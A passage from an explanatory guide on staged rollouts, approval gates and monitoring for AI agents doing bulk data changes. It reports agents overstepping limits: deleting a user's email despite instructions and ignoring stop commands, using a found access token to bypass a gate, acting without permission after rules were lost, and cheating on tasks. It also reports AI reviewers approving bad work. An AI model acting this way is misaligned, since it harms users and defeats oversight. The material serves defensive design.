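But if the agent wrongly merged a mother's record with her daughter's, the result would still pass this comparison, because HubSpot would have combined the records exactly as the agent predicted. The user asked the agent to merge duplicates, so the postcondition must also require that both records belonged to one person. A program can test part of this, for example by flagging pairs with different dates of birth. For the rest, somebody has to read a random sample of the merged records.

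Side effects need a separate check, because an agent can complete its task and still do damage elsewhere. *AgentRewardBench* (2025), a collection of over 1,300 runs by web agents, therefore has experts judge success and side effects separately. In the merge, the number of contacts must fall by the number of merges. A program can also test *invariants*, statements that should be true before and after the run. For instance, the total number and value of purchases should stay the same, and every purchase should belong to exactly one contact. *Crisis to Calm*, the slides from a QCon talk about Netflix, lists similar data checks: integrity checks, duplicate detection, object counts and semantic checks. Operators can switch off each check, change its threshold or exclude certain cases.

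To check downstream health, the company can compare the workflows and Salesforce connections that stopped with those it expected to stop. It can also ask its support staff to watch for complaints from the merged customers. A complaint about mixed-up orders is strong evidence of harm, but it may come late. The daughter may not notice for weeks that her order updates now go to her mother, so a lack of complaints is only weak evidence that the merges were safe.

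### Why system metrics can miss the damage

Companies usually monitor their systems for failed requests, slow responses and overloaded machines. These measurements show whether a system is carrying out its instructions, so they can look normal even when an instruction is bad. Atlassian writes that its monitoring missed the deletion of 883 customer sites because the script used a standard workflow. After the first customer complained, engineers took 67 minutes to connect the complaint with the script. The deletions had also removed some customers' contact details, so those customers couldn't file support tickets in the normal way. A company that relies on complaints should therefore make sure the operation can't prevent people from reporting problems.

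*The Data Canary* (Amados, 2026) describes a similar gap in Netflix's checks. An engineer's manual fix for an earlier problem emptied a data feed for some titles, and viewers had trouble playing them. Netflix's canaries for new code didn't detect the problem because no code had changed.

Netflix now tests each new version of its catalogue data on a canary group of servers, while a baseline group serves the current version. The main signal is how often viewers start playing a video. Amados reports that this works better than error rates or response times, because a service can deliver bad data without producing any errors itself. To test the system, engineers corrupted the catalogue, for example by blocking popular titles, while sending about 0.2% of global traffic through the test. The system detected the problems in 2.5 to 4 minutes and blocked publication.

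### How automated canary analysis works

Many software companies have automated the comparison between the canary and the control group. At Google, the program that releases a change sends the Canary Analysis Service (CAS) a list of the canary machines, the control machines, and the period to compare. According to Davidovič and Beyer, CAS needs at least five minutes of data. For each metric, such as the crash rate, a statistical function compares the two groups and returns a pass or a fail. If any check fails, the whole canary fails. If CAS can't determine a result, it returns "none" instead of a pass.

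CAS observes the systems it evaluates but never changes them. It also learns which failures are typical of a system and ignores them. This reduces false alarms, but if an engineer keeps retrying a harmful change, CAS eventually treats the harm as normal.

Google and Netflix also developed Kayenta, a free tool for canary analysis whose release SiliconANGLE (2018) reported in April 2018. It works with Spinnaker, a program for releasing software, and gives each canary a score from 0 to 100. Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works* explains the default method, which has five steps:

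1. **Choose the metrics.** The team selects measurements such as error counts and response times, and sorts them into groups.
2. **Collect the data.** Kayenta gathers the same measurements from the canary and from a baseline, a newly started copy of the old version. A new copy makes the comparison fairer, since servers that have run for days may be faster simply because their caches are full.
3. **Compare each metric.** Kayenta uses the Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks the values from both groups together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. The values don't have to follow a bell curve. Kayenta flags a metric only if the 98% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely outside a tolerance band around zero, whose half-width is a quarter of the estimated difference. If the canary seems to be 40 milliseconds slower, for example, the whole interval must lie above 10 milliseconds.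 The team can also require a minimum increase, such as 20%.
4. **Calculate the score.** Each group's score is the percentage of its metrics that passed, and the total is a weighted average of the groups.
5. **Decide.** Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary* suggests starting with thresholds of 75 and 95. A score of 95 or more passes, and a score below 75 fails. For scores in between, a team can have a person decide, as Kaul and Phillips, in *Introducing Kayenta*, explain.

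An average can hide a serious failure. If a canary has one group of 20 metrics and one of them fails, the canary scores 95 and passes. Teams can prevent this by marking a metric as critical, so that a large enough deterioration in it reduces the total score to zero. Missing data can also be hidden, because Kayenta by default leaves metrics without data out of the score. It fails the canary automatically only if at least half of the metrics have no data, so a canary can score 100 with 40% of its metrics missing.

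### Problems with before/after comparisons and too many metrics

Comparing the system before and after a change is simpler than using a control group, but less reliable. Google warns that time is one of the biggest sources of variation in such measurements. After a Monday release, for example, a before/after comparison would compare a working day with a weekend. If the agent merges its 50 canary pairs on the day the company sends out its monthly invoices, calls to customer support will rise, and the merge will look like the cause. A control group of 50 unmerged pairs would show the same rise, indicating that the merge was not responsible. Without a control group, a quiet afternoon could also hide problems that the merge has caused.

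The measurement period can cause a similar error. If a canary runs for 30 minutes but the metric counts errors over the past hour, the count includes errors from before the canary started. Yakimenko (2020), in *Canary Evaluation (for fun and profit)*, also advises against comparing servers in different places or a server that has just started with one that has been running for a while.

Adding metrics increases the risk of false alarms. If each metric has a 2% chance of a false alarm and one failure stops the run, 12 independent metrics stop about 22% of healthy runs, and 100 metrics stop 87%. Averaging the results, as Kayenta does, makes one false alarm less damaging but one real failure easier to overlook. Google recommends ranking metrics by how well they indicate user-visible problems and using perhaps a dozen at most.

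A team can test its metrics by comparing the old version with itself. Duftler and Graff explain in *Performing Automated Canary Analysis Across a Diverse Set of Cloud Platforms* that if this comparison fails, the metrics are probably poor indicators, although the old version may also have a fault nobody has noticed. The team can test its data checks in a similar way by running them on records the agent hasn't touched, where they should find nothing wrong.

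### What replaces traffic in a one-off data change

Automated canary analysis needs a steady stream of measurements. Under Spinnaker's recommendations, an analysis should have at least 50 per metric and will usually last several hours. Fifty merged customers can't supply that much data. If each contacts the company about once every two months, the company receives fewer than one call or message a day from all fifty.

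But for a one-off data change, unlike a software release, the company can often specify the correct result for each item. A program can then check every item exactly, without a statistical test. If the postal address in a combined record differs from the predicted one, that record needs attention even if the other 49 are correct.

Before/after comparison is also reliable for the contents of records, because an address doesn't change with the time of day. If a colleague edits a record during the run, the change history should show who did it. A control group is still useful for anything that can fail independently of the run, such as the Salesforce sync.

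The company can also create some test traffic with a program that looks up each merged customer by their old e-mail address, opens their account page and generates their next invoice without sending it. This uses the data as staff and other systems will later, so it can expose faults that comparing fields would miss.

### AI models as checkers

Even with these checks, someone has to judge whether each pair of records belonged to one person. An hour of human review per wave is expensive enough that a company may want to have another AI model do it. Recent studies suggest that the result depends heavily on what the reviewing model can see and how it reaches its verdict.

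Advani gave five models records of customer-service conversations and asked whether the agent had completed the task. The best result was 0.64, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The models tended to judge a task complete when the closing message was confident, and giving them the full task specification didn't help. A simple program that learned from word patterns scored about 0.83. When each method could flag a tenth of the conversations, the program found 72% of the false claims of success and the best model found 13%. Half of the program's flags were false alarms, so Advani recommends using it only to choose which cases a person should review, and checking the data directly when the stakes are high.

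In *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), one model did a programming task and another decided whether to approve the work. Where the reviewing model gave a verdict, it approved 49% of the work that an automatic grader rejected. The rate ranged from 36% for GPT-5.4 Mini to 77% for Gemini 3 Flash. If missing verdicts count as refusals, the overall figure falls to 22%. Some reviewers approved work without looking at the evidence, and others repeated the first model's claim that it had finished.

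These were small or older models, and newer ones may be better reviewers, but *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) found that putting a better model into two older checking systems helped only modestly. A redesigned system agreed with people as often as people agreed with each other, and it reduced false positives to nearly zero, compared with at least 45% and 22% for the older systems. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, a reviewing model could generally detect false claims of success by comparing them with the agent's requests.

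A capable reviewer can still share the agent's mistakes. Suppose the agent has wrongly merged three families in the canary. A reviewer with an independent 80% chance of catching each error would miss all three less than 1% of the time. But if the reviewing model also treats a shared landline and surname as proof of identity, it will miss all three every time. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) warns of the same problem in AI-assisted economic theory, where an error passes undetected if the model that proposes a proof and the model that checks it share a false assumption.

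Using a model from another company may reduce this risk, but giving the reviewer different evidence helps more. The reviewer could see both purchase histories and any dates of birth, but not the agent's decision or its reasons. It should have read-only access. When Kim and colleagues separated the roles only through instructions, reviewing models tried to edit the code 256 times, compared with 72 times when the operating system enforced the separation.

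When the company can state a requirement as an exact rule, an ordinary program outside the agent is a better checker than a model. It reads the records directly instead of relying on the agent's account of its work, and it applies the same rule each time. The agent can write this program, but someone has to test it before relying on it. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked 19 models to write checking programs for 222 tasks. Depending on the model, the programs rejected 79–96% of the bad solutions but accepted only 21–70% of the good ones. GPT-6 Astra did best overall, rejecting 95% of the bad solutions and accepting 67% of the good ones. In one banking task, its program rejected all nine valid solutions because its list of permitted actions left out a harmless lookup.

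The agents' own tests often missed such faults because they relied on the same assumptions as the programs. Some agents never confirmed that their program would accept a correct solution. A program that rejects everything will at least stop the run, but people will be tempted to switch it off. The company should test each check on merges it knows to be correct and on deliberately wrong ones in a sandbox.

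The software that runs the checks can fail too. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) found that only 0.7–2.3% of the tests its AI verifier wrote were wrong. A larger source of error was the study's own test software, which silently failed every test of a certain type. This was discovered only when the AI that had built the program rejected the results. The paper recommends that test software distinguish between a test that failed and a test that it couldn't run.

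### A promotion rule from start to finish

Suppose the company decides before the run that it can repair up to 60 wrong merges by hand. It tests its checks, saves the predicted values, and sets aside 50 unmerged pairs as a control group. The agent then merges the 50 canary pairs and waits half an hour. The company has agreed on these thresholds in advance:

| Signal | Check | Pass | Refer to a person | Stop |
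|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool success | HubSpot's responses | 50 successes | 1 or 2 errors or timeouts | 3 or more |
| Intended change: contents | Combined records against predicted values | No differences | Any result still unknown | Any wrong value |
| Intended change: identity | A reviewer reads all 50 records | All 50 correct | Any pair the reviewer can't decide | Any wrong merge |
| No side effects | Contact count, purchase totals, edits outside the slice | Everything reconciles | A difference that other staff may have caused | Any edit by the agent outside the slice |
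| Downstream health | Workflows, Salesforce sync, complaints | Only the expected stops | A complaint, or a fault that also affects the control group | An unexpected fault only among merged contacts |

One "stop" ends the run, whatever the other results are. If there is no "stop" but at least one "refer", the run waits until a person resolves it. Missing data counts as "refer". The company doesn't average the results, because a correct contact count can't make up for a merged family.

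In the canary, HubSpot reports 49 successes and one timeout, and the table has 52 fewer contacts instead of the expected 50. Both results go to a person. The combined record shows that the merge that timed out did take place, and the change history shows that a colleague deleted two test contacts that morning. The reviewer finds no wrong merges, and the other checks pass, so the run can continue.

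The size of the next wave still has to fit the evidence. After 50 clean merges, the error rate could be as high as 5.8%, or about 12 wrong merges in the next 200, which is within the limit of 60. After that wave, programs check all 200 records and the reviewer reads a random 50. If these are clean too, the upper bound on the error rate falls to about 3%, or up to about 30 wrong merges in the following wave of 1,000. Another clean sample of 50 would lower it to about 2%, or up to about 54 wrong merges in the last 2,750.

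But in the wave of 200, the reviewer finds that the agent has merged the records of a mother and daughter. Every automated check passed the merge, because neither record had a date of birth and HubSpot had combined them as predicted. The rule stops the run. With one wrong merge among 100 reviewed, the best estimate is about 38 more in the remaining 3,750 pairs, but there could be as many as 175, far more than the company can repair. The reviewer also has to read the other 150 records in that wave, and the corrected matching rule needs a new canary.

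This rule will sometimes stop a run that the company would have been happy to finish. If the agent gets only one pair in 1,000 wrong, the 150 planned reviews still have about a 14% chance of finding an error. The company can accept this because a restart costs only about $100.

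## Who decides to widen and who can stop the run

The agent, an automatic controller or a person could apply the promotion rule in the customer merge. The agent is the fastest because it already has the instruction and the canary's results in its context and can start the next wave at any hour.

But the agent would be judging its own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models from 2024 and 2025 rate the risk or correctness of actions. The models often judged an action more harshly in a fresh conversation than when it appeared as their own earlier step. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve code that followed an attacker's hidden instructions when the code appeared as its own. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but 0 when the disclosure appeared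 as its own earlier step. Giving models more time to reason didn't reliably reduce the bias.

A company can avoid much of this bias by starting a new conversation for the review, but the reviewing model may still be lenient. When Anthropic built a coding system with a separate evaluating agent, the evaluator at first found real faults and then talked itself into approving the work anyway.

An unnecessary stop in the merge costs about $100, while widening a bad run to the whole list costs $9,600 in repairs. So it makes sense to let anyone who notices a problem stop the run, including the agent and the support staff, but to let very few widen it.

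### Automatic controllers

An automatic controller is a program outside the agent that applies the promotion rule. It doesn't get tired, and the agent can't easily persuade it. In Claude Code's auto mode, for example, a second model checks the agent's riskier actions before they happen. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this model receives the user's messages and the agent's requests but not the agent's explanations, which might sway its decision.

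Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares auto mode's check with human review. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. At Anthropic, the check also stopped an agent about to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, which are small units of running software.

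A controller can only use the information it receives. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the automatic checkers of three coding agents and found that they approved 54–93% of the actions that the test defined as beyond the user's authorization. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose, and the checker let it delete a colleague's. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Stronger models didn't consistently do better. With the missing rules added to the requests, the checkers approved 8–26% of the forbidden actions and also blocked fewer legitimate ones.

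A stricter approval gate refers more decisions to people. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, built a gate that simulates each proposed repair to a failing online service, carries out the low-risk ones and refers the rest to a person. Raising the threshold for automatic approval from 0.3 to 0.9 cut the rate of harm from 12% to under 2%, but increased the share of repairs referred to a person from 5% to 80%. The gate could still automatically carry out a repair that looked safe in the simulation but was aimed at the wrong service.

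### Approval by habit

A person knows things nobody wrote down, such as how bad it would be for the company to merge a mother's record with her daughter's. A person can also answer for the decision afterwards. But people who have to approve many requests stop reading them. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and its August figure was 97%.

Most of those requests were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. The experiment with dangerous commands is better evidence. Testers caught about 17% of those commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were working in a test environment, though, and may have been less careful than with their own files.

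Human review also added very little to the automatic check. Only six of the 1,053 testers caught a command that auto mode had missed, so the two together would have blocked 89.6% instead of 89.0%. A person should therefore be consulted only rarely, and on questions the controller doesn't already decide.

A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, which avoids the prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

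Writing permission rules in advance doesn't help if the rules just tell the agent to ask. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day. Some first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. In this group, about 60% of the actions that exceeded the agent's task went ahead, nearly all because the participant approved them when asked. The group blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who decided on each action individually.

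After the canary, a staged merge of 4,000 pairs needs only three decisions to widen, each about a plan presented with the results so far. People seem to take these decisions more seriously than individual requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are shown, compared with 3% of individual requests, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

Whether a controller or a person decides can depend on what is at stake. AWS's *Predictable task execution* recommends three levels of oversight according to risk and reversibility: the agent acts alone, acts and notifies someone, or waits for approval. A controller could promote every wave of a variable renaming that version control can reverse. Nobody can reverse the merge, so a person should approve each promotion, though the controller should also be able to stop the run. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes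 changes to production infrastructure themselves.

### Where to put the gate

The simplest gate is a sentence in the agent's instructions, such as "merge 50 pairs, then wait for my approval". It works only if the model retains the instruction, interprets it correctly and follows it. Yan cites a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to. Anthropic's guide to Claude Code calls written instructions "advisory" and recommends *hooks* for anything that must happen every time. Hooks are scripts that the surrounding software runs automatically at fixed points.

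A gate in that software can hold back a request before it reaches HubSpot. *Metis* (2026) describes one that settles every open permission question in a batch before the first action takes effect, so the agent won't have processed 29 items by the time a reviewer objects to the thirtieth. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), the software saves the complete request while it waits for approval and then executes the saved copy, so the agent can't change the request in between.

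But an agent may get around such a gate, as the agent at PocketOS did when it found an access token in an unrelated file. If the merge agent can read the company's HubSpot token, it can write a script that sends merge requests directly.

A gate in the service covers every route. Ideally, HubSpot would accept a list of approved record IDs for each wave and reject merges of any other records. Its merge request doesn't support this, but the company can get nearly the same effect by giving the token only to the small program that checks record IDs between the agent and HubSpot.

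This gate works even if the agent forgets its instructions, obeys a command hidden in a customer's notes or wrongly believes that someone has approved the next wave. A request for the fifty-first pair still fails because that pair isn't on the list. But the gate doesn't check whether the list is right. If someone had approved Atlassian's list of 883 site IDs, such a gate would have allowed every deletion.

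In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), five models carried out tasks under instructions that stated exactly when they had permission to act, and the permission sometimes changed while they worked. When nobody notified them of the change, all five mostly finished the task without valid permission, even where they could have looked up their current permission. In a set of coding tasks, three of the models published to a live system in all twelve cases where someone had withdrawn approval. When the publishing service checked the approval itself, it blocked all of these attempts. After most refusals, the agents instead published to a test system, which they had permission to do.

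Such a check costs little time. Santos-Grueiro's added less than a millisecond on average to each request, or under four seconds for 4,000 merges.

### One permission for each wave

For the merge, the process could work like this:

1. The agent submits its plan, its frozen script and the full list of 4,000 pairs. The gate saves them and computes their fingerprint.
2. The gate, not the agent, draws 50 pairs at random.
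3. The approver permits those 50 merges for the next hour.
4. The agent merges the pairs. The gate crosses each one off and rejects every other request.
5. After the bake time, a checking program with read-only access collects the results. The agent can add comments, but they don't count as evidence.
6. If the results pass, the approver permits the next 200 merges. Without a new permission, nothing happens.

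In *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026), one reply can approve a batch of explicitly listed items, and each item keeps its own limits. Here, the approver wouldn't have to click 200 times, and each permission would still cover only one merge of one particular pair.

The permission should expire because the facts behind it can change. If the reviewer approves a wave on Friday evening and the agent starts it on Monday, a colleague may have corrected some of the records in the meantime. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories about flawed approvals in three agent products. In 12 of them, the approval didn't cover what the agent did, and in five it remained valid after a relevant change, such as a rewritten script. The gate can prevent both problems if, immediately before each merge, it compares the request, the script and the records' last-modified times with those the reviewer approved.

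Requiring separate permission for each wave also prevents an old approval from counting as a new one. Anthropic tested its automatic check on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted, and the check missed 17% of them. In most of the misses the company examined, the model identified the danger but treated something the user had said or approved earlier as consent. A controller could make the same mistake and treat approval of the canary as approval of the last 2,750 merges.

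Someone can stop the run by canceling the current permission. This doesn't require the agent to read a message or agree, but HubSpot may still complete requests it has already accepted. The company should name one person who is on duty during the run and has the authority to stop it without asking anyone.

A company should also test what happens when an agent runs unattended. Claude Code's auto mode hands control to a person after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that an unattended session ends at that point, but according to its guide, repeated blocks don't stop such a run. An overnight merge therefore needs a limit in the company's own gate.

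### What the approver should see

Approval prompts often give users too little information to judge the action they are approving. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in commercial products show one line with the raw command. That line may only name a script, so the user can't see what the script will do.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured how much better information helps people judge an agent's requests. They asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject requests, half of which broke the user's rules. In one example, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asked to send a harmless-looking file that contained the raw invoices.

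Volunteers who saw a short description approved 55% of the forbidden requests. The rate fell to 43% with the exact details of the action, and to 33% with the user's original rules and a full log as well. It was 24% with a version that presented the same facts as the log but summarised their combined effect and linked it to the evidence, though the difference from the log could be due to chance. Better information also made people slightly more likely to reject legitimate requests and raised the typical decision time from 16 to 33 seconds.

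For the first promotion in the merge, the approver might see this:

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Merge records only if they belong to the same person |
| Request | Merge the next 200 pairs with the same script |
| List | 4,000 pairs, from a search of all 50,000 records on Tuesday at 09:00; 3,950 remain |
| Canary results | 50 merged, 50 read by a reviewer, none wrong; up to about 12 of the next 200 could still be wrong |
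| Not tested | No pairs that sync with Salesforce; no effects that take longer than half an hour |
| Undoing it | Not possible; each wrong merge costs about $40 to repair by hand |

A program should fill this in from the saved list and the checks, without using the agent's account. The row on what the canary didn't test is the easiest to leave out, but it may give the approver the best reason to refuse. An approver who sees that the canary included no Salesforce pairs can ask for ten of them before the next wave.

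### From candidate to commitment

In November 2026, Lonkar proposed a formal version of this process for agents that change their own prompts, memory or tools. Each change passes through four states:

- **Candidate:** the agent has proposed a change and frozen it.
- **Audit-passed:** the change has improved at least one chosen measure on fresh test cases without making any protected ability much worse. It has also passed mandatory checks, such as limits on permissions, which a high score can't outweigh.
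- **Canary:** the changed agent works with limited traffic, tools or permissions.
- **Committed:** the change becomes permanent.

The canary must have "an explicit stop condition and an explicit authority to stop". The agent that proposes a change doesn't control the audit, and another authority decides which risks are acceptable. If the evidence is inconclusive, the old version stays.

Most of this also works for a bulk operation. The agent proposes the merge, an independent program checks it, and a person with authority sets the limits in advance. If the results are inconclusive, the run doesn't widen.

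The last two states apply less well to bulk operations, because the company can restore an agent's old version but can't undo a merge. Each wave commits the company to its changes, so the audit before the canary has to be stricter than for a new prompt. Lonkar makes a similar point about agents that can modify records, and suggests they may need a trial without real effects, or approval before each action, instead of a live canary.

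### Dual control

Banks have long required two people for risky transactions. One employee enters a large payment and another releases it. In IT change management, one engineer plans a change and a colleague approves it. A gate that requires a person's permission applies the same principle to an agent, which cannot continue the run alone.

But the bank's second employee checks a single payment. Someone who approves a plan to update 50,000 records approves a method, and whether that covers the individual decisions depends on how the agent makes them. If a frozen script applies a rule to a fixed list, the rule and the list determine every result, and a careful approver can check both. If the agent judges each record separately, the approver can't check those judgements because the agent hasn't made them yet.

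One person could not realistically make 50,000 approval decisions one at a time. At 33 seconds each, they would take about 460 hours, and the person would be approving out of habit long before the end.

The agent can narrow this gap by saving all its decisions in advance, so that the approver signs that exact list. This is similar to how a manager checks the number of payments, the total and a few individual salaries before releasing a payroll file.

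The second check also has to be independent. Two agents that share a model and an access token don't provide dual control, because they are likely to make the same mistakes and either could carry out the merge alone.

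## Failures in the agent that appear only in long runs

A gate limits how far an agent can go, but the person who approves the next wave still relies on the canary to predict the agent's behaviour. That prediction can fail even when the procedure is frozen, because an agent may behave differently late in a long session. This happened to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, whose agent began deleting her email in the incident described earlier.

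### A test inbox and a real one

Yue used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that ran on a Mac mini in her home and took instructions through a chat app. For weeks it had gone through a small "toy" inbox and suggested messages to archive or delete. According to the posts that Willison (2026) reproduces, she gave it her real inbox in February 2026 with the same request and added "don't action until I tell you to", but it started deleting messages anyway.

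Yue's screenshot shows that at 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", while the agent kept running commands. In a comment inside one command, it described a "nuclear option" of trashing everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its keep list. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes there.

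The posts and screenshot are good evidence that the agent acted against her instruction and continued after she objected. How much she lost is less clear. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports hundreds of deleted messages and Dataconomy reports more than 200, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent "attempted to delete" emails.

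The cause is uncertain too. Yue wrote that the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and that compaction lost her instruction. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* presents this explanation as her belief. A leftover instruction may also have contributed, since Yue had removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files but said she might have missed something. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director*, the agent was already archiving old mail from other accounts when she made the request, so it may have treated her inbox as part of that job. The compaction summary would help settle the question, but Yue's posts don't include it.

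The failure to stop probably had a separate cause. OpenClaw treats certain phrases as commands to abort a run. Release notes published within days of the incident list "stop openclaw" and the exact words "do not do that" as additions to those phrases (OpenClaw, 2026). At least two of Yue's messages therefore probably reached the model as ordinary conversation. The same messages might also have failed with the toy inbox, but she never had to stop the agent there.

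### Why a short canary never reaches compaction

Developers measure a model's context in *tokens*, short pieces of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. Compaction keeps a session within the model's limit:

1. The history grows with every instruction, request and result.
2. The program around the model compares the history's length with a threshold. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, put the usual threshold at 90–95% of the limit.
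3. When the history reaches the threshold, the program asks a model to summarise it.
4. The summary replaces the older history. OpenClaw's *Compaction* explains that the program keeps recent messages intact and saves the full history on disk, but the model no longer sees the older part.
5. The agent continues from the summary. If the history fills up again, the next summary is partly a summary of the last one.

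Let *L* be the model's limit, *α* the threshold as a share of it, *b* the length of the initial instructions and *c* the average number of tokens that each item adds. The first compaction comes after about

(*αL* − *b*) / *c*

items. Suppose an agent judges each pair of customer records itself in one long session. The limit is 200,000 tokens, the threshold is 90%, the instructions take 10,000 tokens and each pair adds 1,000. The first compaction then comes after 170 pairs. A canary of 50 pairs ends at 60,000 tokens, far below the threshold. If the session continues through all 4,000 pairs, the agent will judge about 96% of them after at least one compaction. With a limit of a million tokens, the first compaction comes after 890 pairs, in the middle of the wave of 1,000.

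Drawing the canary's records at random doesn't help detect failures that appear only in long runs, because the agent still processes the canary at the start of the session. Repeating the test doesn't help either if every repetition is short. For example, weeks of success with a toy inbox don't test compaction if the inbox never fills the context.

### What happens when the summary omits a rule

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated Yue's situation with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Their simulated inbox held 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens. They asked the agent to suggest deletions but not to act until told to. They compacted the history when it passed 100,000 tokens, then told the agent to continue, without ever approving a deletion.

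The agent deleted no emails before compaction, but it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions afterwards. The instruction survived in the summaries of only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in two of those 25 (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). The 100 sessions came from 20 summaries, each continued with five different prompts such as "Keep going", so these percentages are less precise than they would be with 100 independent sessions.

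In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) found a similar pattern with seven models and nine kinds of task. The agent received a rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company, and later a request that would break it. No model broke a rule when it had the full history. After the history was compacted into a summary once, the violation rate rose to 30% overall and to 59% for two of the models. Across five of the models, the rate was 0% when the summary kept the rule and 38% when it didn't.

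Losing the limits on an agent's authority seems to matter more than shortening its history. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two kinds of summary, one that kept those limits and one that deliberately left them out. Five models worked on simulated tasks, such as preparing to roll back a faulty software release, where the agent needed approval to carry out the rollback. Agents took no unauthorised actions when given the full history or the summary that kept the limits, but they did in 87% of the runs where the summary omitted them.

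The 87% figure comes from four scenarios chosen because agents had often overstepped in them. Across all ten scenarios in the larger experiment, the rate was 62%. In an earlier experiment on six other scenarios, agents overstepped in 9% of the runs that gave them an opportunity, even with the rules in view. They never overstepped where the forbidden action was unavailable.

### Which instructions disappear

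Salle and colleagues examined 44 real sessions between programmers and coding agents, which contained 269 instructions given before the conversation was compacted into a summary. The summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but about 36% of those about how to work or what to leave alone. The researchers suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, which doesn't include prohibitions. An agent can also recover its progress by rereading its files, but a prohibition may exist only in the conversation.

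A bulk operation's rules usually come at the start, where they are most likely to be lost when the history is summarised. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, a model's summaries kept 36% of rules from the beginning of the history, 57% from the middle and 80% from the end. Longer histories also lose more, because their summaries are only slightly longer. One model's summaries averaged 672 tokens for a history of 10,000 tokens and 857 for one of 100,000.

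Later compactions add to the loss. On a programming task with three rules against cheating, Salle and colleagues found that the first summary omitted about one rule on average and the tenth omitted about two, even though the model was instructed to include constraints. In Chen's tests, violations rose from 0% without compaction to 78% after four rounds of compaction.

Checks on the finished work may not reveal any of this. Two of the models Salle and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored about the same on long tasks whether compaction came early and often or late. An agent can therefore keep merging records competently after it has lost the instruction to stop at 200.

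Estimates of how often summaries drop rules differ between studies. Wang and colleagues found that summaries kept 17% of the rules the researchers had inserted and at most 29% of those that occurred naturally in software tasks. In the real sessions, about 64% of comparable instructions survived. Much of the difference is probably due to which model wrote the summaries. Wang and colleagues mostly used small open models, while the real sessions came from Claude Code. In Chen's tests, the same agent broke rules in 7% of runs when it used its own summaries and 53% when another model wrote them.

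None of these figures is the rate of violations in deployed systems. Chen made the summaries unusually short, and Ying and colleagues removed the rules on purpose. Salle and colleagues read summaries from real use but didn't measure what the agents did next. On their programming task, agents had started cheating before the first compaction, so a lost rule can't explain how the cheating began. The experiments show that compaction can cause a violation, but a company has to measure how often this happens with its own model and settings.

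### Loops, skipped items and false reports

An agent can also lose track of its work when its notes are summarized. In *Same Context, Different Agents*, Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran seven models on 1,514 long data-analysis tasks, with and without a form of compaction that rewrites the agent's notes after every step. Compaction made repeated actions more common in all three groups of models. In one case, GPT-5.5 recorded an answer by its ninth step and then spent about 300 more steps "verifying" it. Repeated lookups only waste money, but an agent that repeats actions while e-mailing customers about overdue invoices can send someone a second reminder.

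An agent may also stop too soon. In early trials of the inbox experiment, the agent sometimes wrongly concluded that it had covered the whole inbox, so Wang and colleagues had the simulated user tell it how many messages remained. Sourati and colleagues found that two weaker models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash, gave up in about 15% of runs because they had supposedly found no relevant data. At least one of the stronger models solved 80% of those tasks. These runs had no compaction, so a long task alone can cause this problem.

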